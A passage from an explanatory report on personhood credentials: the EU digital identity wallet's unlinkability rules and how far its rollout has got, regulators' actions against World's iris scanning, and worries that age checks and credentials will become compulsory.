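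The European wallet mainly holds official documents, but the law behind it also contains safeguards that a personhood credential would need. *Enabling Anonymous Credentials for Digital Identity Wallets* (Bormann and Lehmann, 2026) quotes two of them. One bans tracking by issuers or anyone else, and the other requires the wallet to support unlinkability wherever a service doesn't need to identify the user. *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet* (Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis, 2026) notes that the law originally said "unlikeability", an error corrected in April 2025.

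In June 2024 more than a dozen cryptographers, including Lehmann and Hoepman, told the European Commission that the planned design, which used ordinary signatures, couldn't meet these requirements. They recommended anonymous credentials, such as those based on BBS signatures. Bormann and Lehmann say the law sets a goal that can't be reached with the technology its rulebook requires.

The designers responded by issuing single-use credentials in batches, but Flamini and colleagues note that an issuer and a service can still identify Alice if they work together. *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (II)*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), describes the same risk without cooperation if someone breaks into both of their databases. The wallet therefore relies on the law and good security to prevent identification, whereas an anonymous credential would rely on mathematics.

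Flamini and colleagues attribute the delay partly to the wallet's first purpose, carrying national identity cards. The cards must use approved cryptography and certified chips, and banks need customers' names anyway. Moro adds that many organizations depend on linking records, for example to detect fraud or meet rules against money laundering. Those organizations would pay for the change, while users would get most of the benefits.

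The technical obstacles are now much smaller. Flamini and colleagues roughly estimate that a BBS signature from the issuer can work with the chips in today's phones in about 350 milliseconds, with a proof of 1.5 kilobytes. They have also designed proofs that hide which issuer signed a credential, so Alice could show that one of the 27 member states had confirmed her age without revealing which one. Such a proof takes less than 5 kilobytes for up to 64 issuers. Lehmann has helped design some of these methods, so she isn't a neutral judge of them. But ETSI, a European standards body, is standardizing two kinds of zero-knowledge proof under consideration for the wallet's second version.

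While the cryptography improved, digital rights groups saw the legal protections getting weaker. In early 2026 the Austrian group epicenter.works objected to several changes in the Commission's draft rules:

- Methods for canceling credentials would only have to be "hindering" tracking, whereas the law requires the wallet to prevent it.
- Every wallet would have to contain a photograph of the user's face.
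- The right to use a pseudonym would cover only logging in, so a website could ask for Alice's real name afterward.
- Certificates that let the wallet detect when a service asks for too much data would be optional.

An open letter published by AK Europa (2026) gives a good test of what the law requires. If someone uses the wallet to prove their age to a pornography website, neither the government nor the website should be able to trace that use.

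Some of the criticism is debatable. Under 2025 rules published on EUR-Lex, services may not refuse pseudonyms unless the law requires them to identify the user. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) welcomed the draft's new article on pseudonyms because it obliged services to accept them for authentication. The Commission adopted amended rules on 15 July. Authorities will now issue the certificates automatically, but wallets don't have to validate them until August 2028.

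The wallet isn't ready in most of Europe. The deadline is 24 December 2026, and in September only three of the 27 countries had delivered one (Euronews, *EU digital wallet*, 2026). On 2 December a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline and that the Commission was still working on certification (Daily Baltic, *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027*, 2026). Germany plans to release its app in January. At a parliamentary hearing in October, experts warned that services would ask people to identify themselves too often (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, *Klappt das mit der digitalen Brieftasche?*, 2026).

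The wallet also isn't a full personhood credential. AEPD's *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (III)* explains that it must create a different pseudonym for each service, but that alone doesn't stop Alice from creating several for the same service. A service that wants one account per person might therefore still ask for her name.

### What regulators decided about World

Regulators and courts in many countries have acted against World, formerly Worldcoin:

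| Place | Decision | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | The government suspended scans in August 2023. In May 2025 the High Court ordered World to delete Kenyans' biometric data. | No proper assessment of the risks, and consent obtained by offering cryptocurrency |
| Spain | In March 2024 the AEPD ordered a halt of up to three months. | Complaints about poor information, scans of minors and no way to withdraw consent |
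| Portugal | In March 2024 the data protection authority ordered a 90-day halt. | Similar complaints, especially about minors |
| Hong Kong | In May 2024 the privacy commissioner told World to stop scanning. | Collecting face and iris images was unnecessary and excessive |
| South Korea | In September 2024 the privacy regulator fined World's foundation and Tools for Humanity about 1.1 billion won, but let scans continue. | Too little information about why they collected data and sent it abroad |
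| Germany | In December 2024 Bavaria's regulator ordered World to let people delete their data, and to delete some early records itself. | No sufficient legal basis for part of the data |
| Brazil | In January 2025 the data protection authority banned payment for scans. | Payment could keep consent from being free |
| Thailand | In November 2025 the regulator ordered World to stop and to delete about 1.2 million people's iris data. | Exchanging cryptocurrency for iris scans |

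None of these decisions rested on a finding that World had followed people around the internet. They concerned enrollment, which zero-knowledge proofs don't cover.

The company maintained that it followed the law. In Spain it accused the AEPD of bypassing Bavaria's regulator, which supervises World in the EU, but a Spanish court refused to lift the order. In April 2024 World introduced in-person age checks and let people delete their iris codes. A month later it announced that it had begun splitting the codes among several organizations and had deleted the old ones.

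World appealed the Bavarian decision and asked the court to decide whether its split codes count as anonymous under European law. If they do, people have no right to have them deleted. No single organization can read a code, which supports World's case. But the system exists to recognize Alice if she comes back, which makes it hard to call the codes anonymous.

Deletion also conflicts with the limit of one credential per person. Once World deletes Alice's code, its software will treat her as a new user, and she can open second accounts just as she could after replacing a lost phone. An issuer could keep a code while the credential is valid and delete it after a waiting period, but then Alice would have to wait for her data to be deleted.

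### From optional to compulsory

Civil liberties groups worry that governments will introduce a credential as a convenience and later require it. Age-check laws show how this might happen. Since July 2025, websites that show pornography in Britain have had to use strong age checks, such as a face scan or photo ID. Since December 2025, large social networks in Australia have had to keep out children under 16. In June 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. These laws aim to protect children, but websites have to check adults too in order to tell who is a child.

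The European wallet is still optional. But according to EDRi's *The eID Wallet still doesn't deserve your full trust* (2026), it was originally meant for public services, and many lawmakers now want to require people to use it to prove their age on social media because they believe it solves the privacy problems of other age checks. This is the best evidence for the objection, because it suggests that better privacy can make compulsory checks easier to pass into law. Compulsory use isn't inevitable, though. France still had no social media ban for under-15s in October 2026, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *International Report October 2026* (2026).

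A credential can also become compulsory without a law. If the forum hides posts from people who haven't proved they are human, Alice can still post without a credential, but hardly anyone will read her.

Another objection is that credentials may discourage anonymous speech. Suppose a nurse wants to report dangerous mistakes at her hospital. Even if the cryptography is sound, she can't check it herself, and she may say nothing because she remembers showing her passport to get the credential. People who distrust the government for good reason are also the most likely to avoid a credential it issues.

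Adler and colleagues agree that anonymity deserves protection, for example for people living under oppressive governments. But they argue that doing without personhood credentials wouldn't preserve today's internet. If AI accounts overwhelm websites, they say, institutions may demand full identification and end up with a record of everything a named person does online. As a warning, they cite a Chinese proposal for a national system that ties online activity to legal identities. China introduced the system in July 2025 as a voluntary service. It gives people a code to use in place of their names, so they reveal less to websites, but the state can still identify the person behind each code.

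Age checks also give this reply some support. Most age-check laws took effect before anonymous credentials were widely available, so websites used face scans and identity documents. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, disclosed that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor. Many of these users had sent the photos to challenge a decision about their age. An anonymous proof of age would have left no ID photos to steal. The cryptographers who recommend such proofs don't necessarily endorse the laws, and Flamini and colleagues call the question of whether people want age checks "a different story".

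The reply works only if the credential replaces identification. The cryptography doesn't stop the forum from accepting Alice's anonymous proof and then asking for her passport as well. The law would have to forbid that, as the EU's rule on pseudonyms does for services that have no legal need to know who someone is. To keep the credential optional, the law would also have to make services offer another way in, such as a small deposit or a slower review by a moderator. Some Sybil identities would get in that way, which may be acceptable for a forum.
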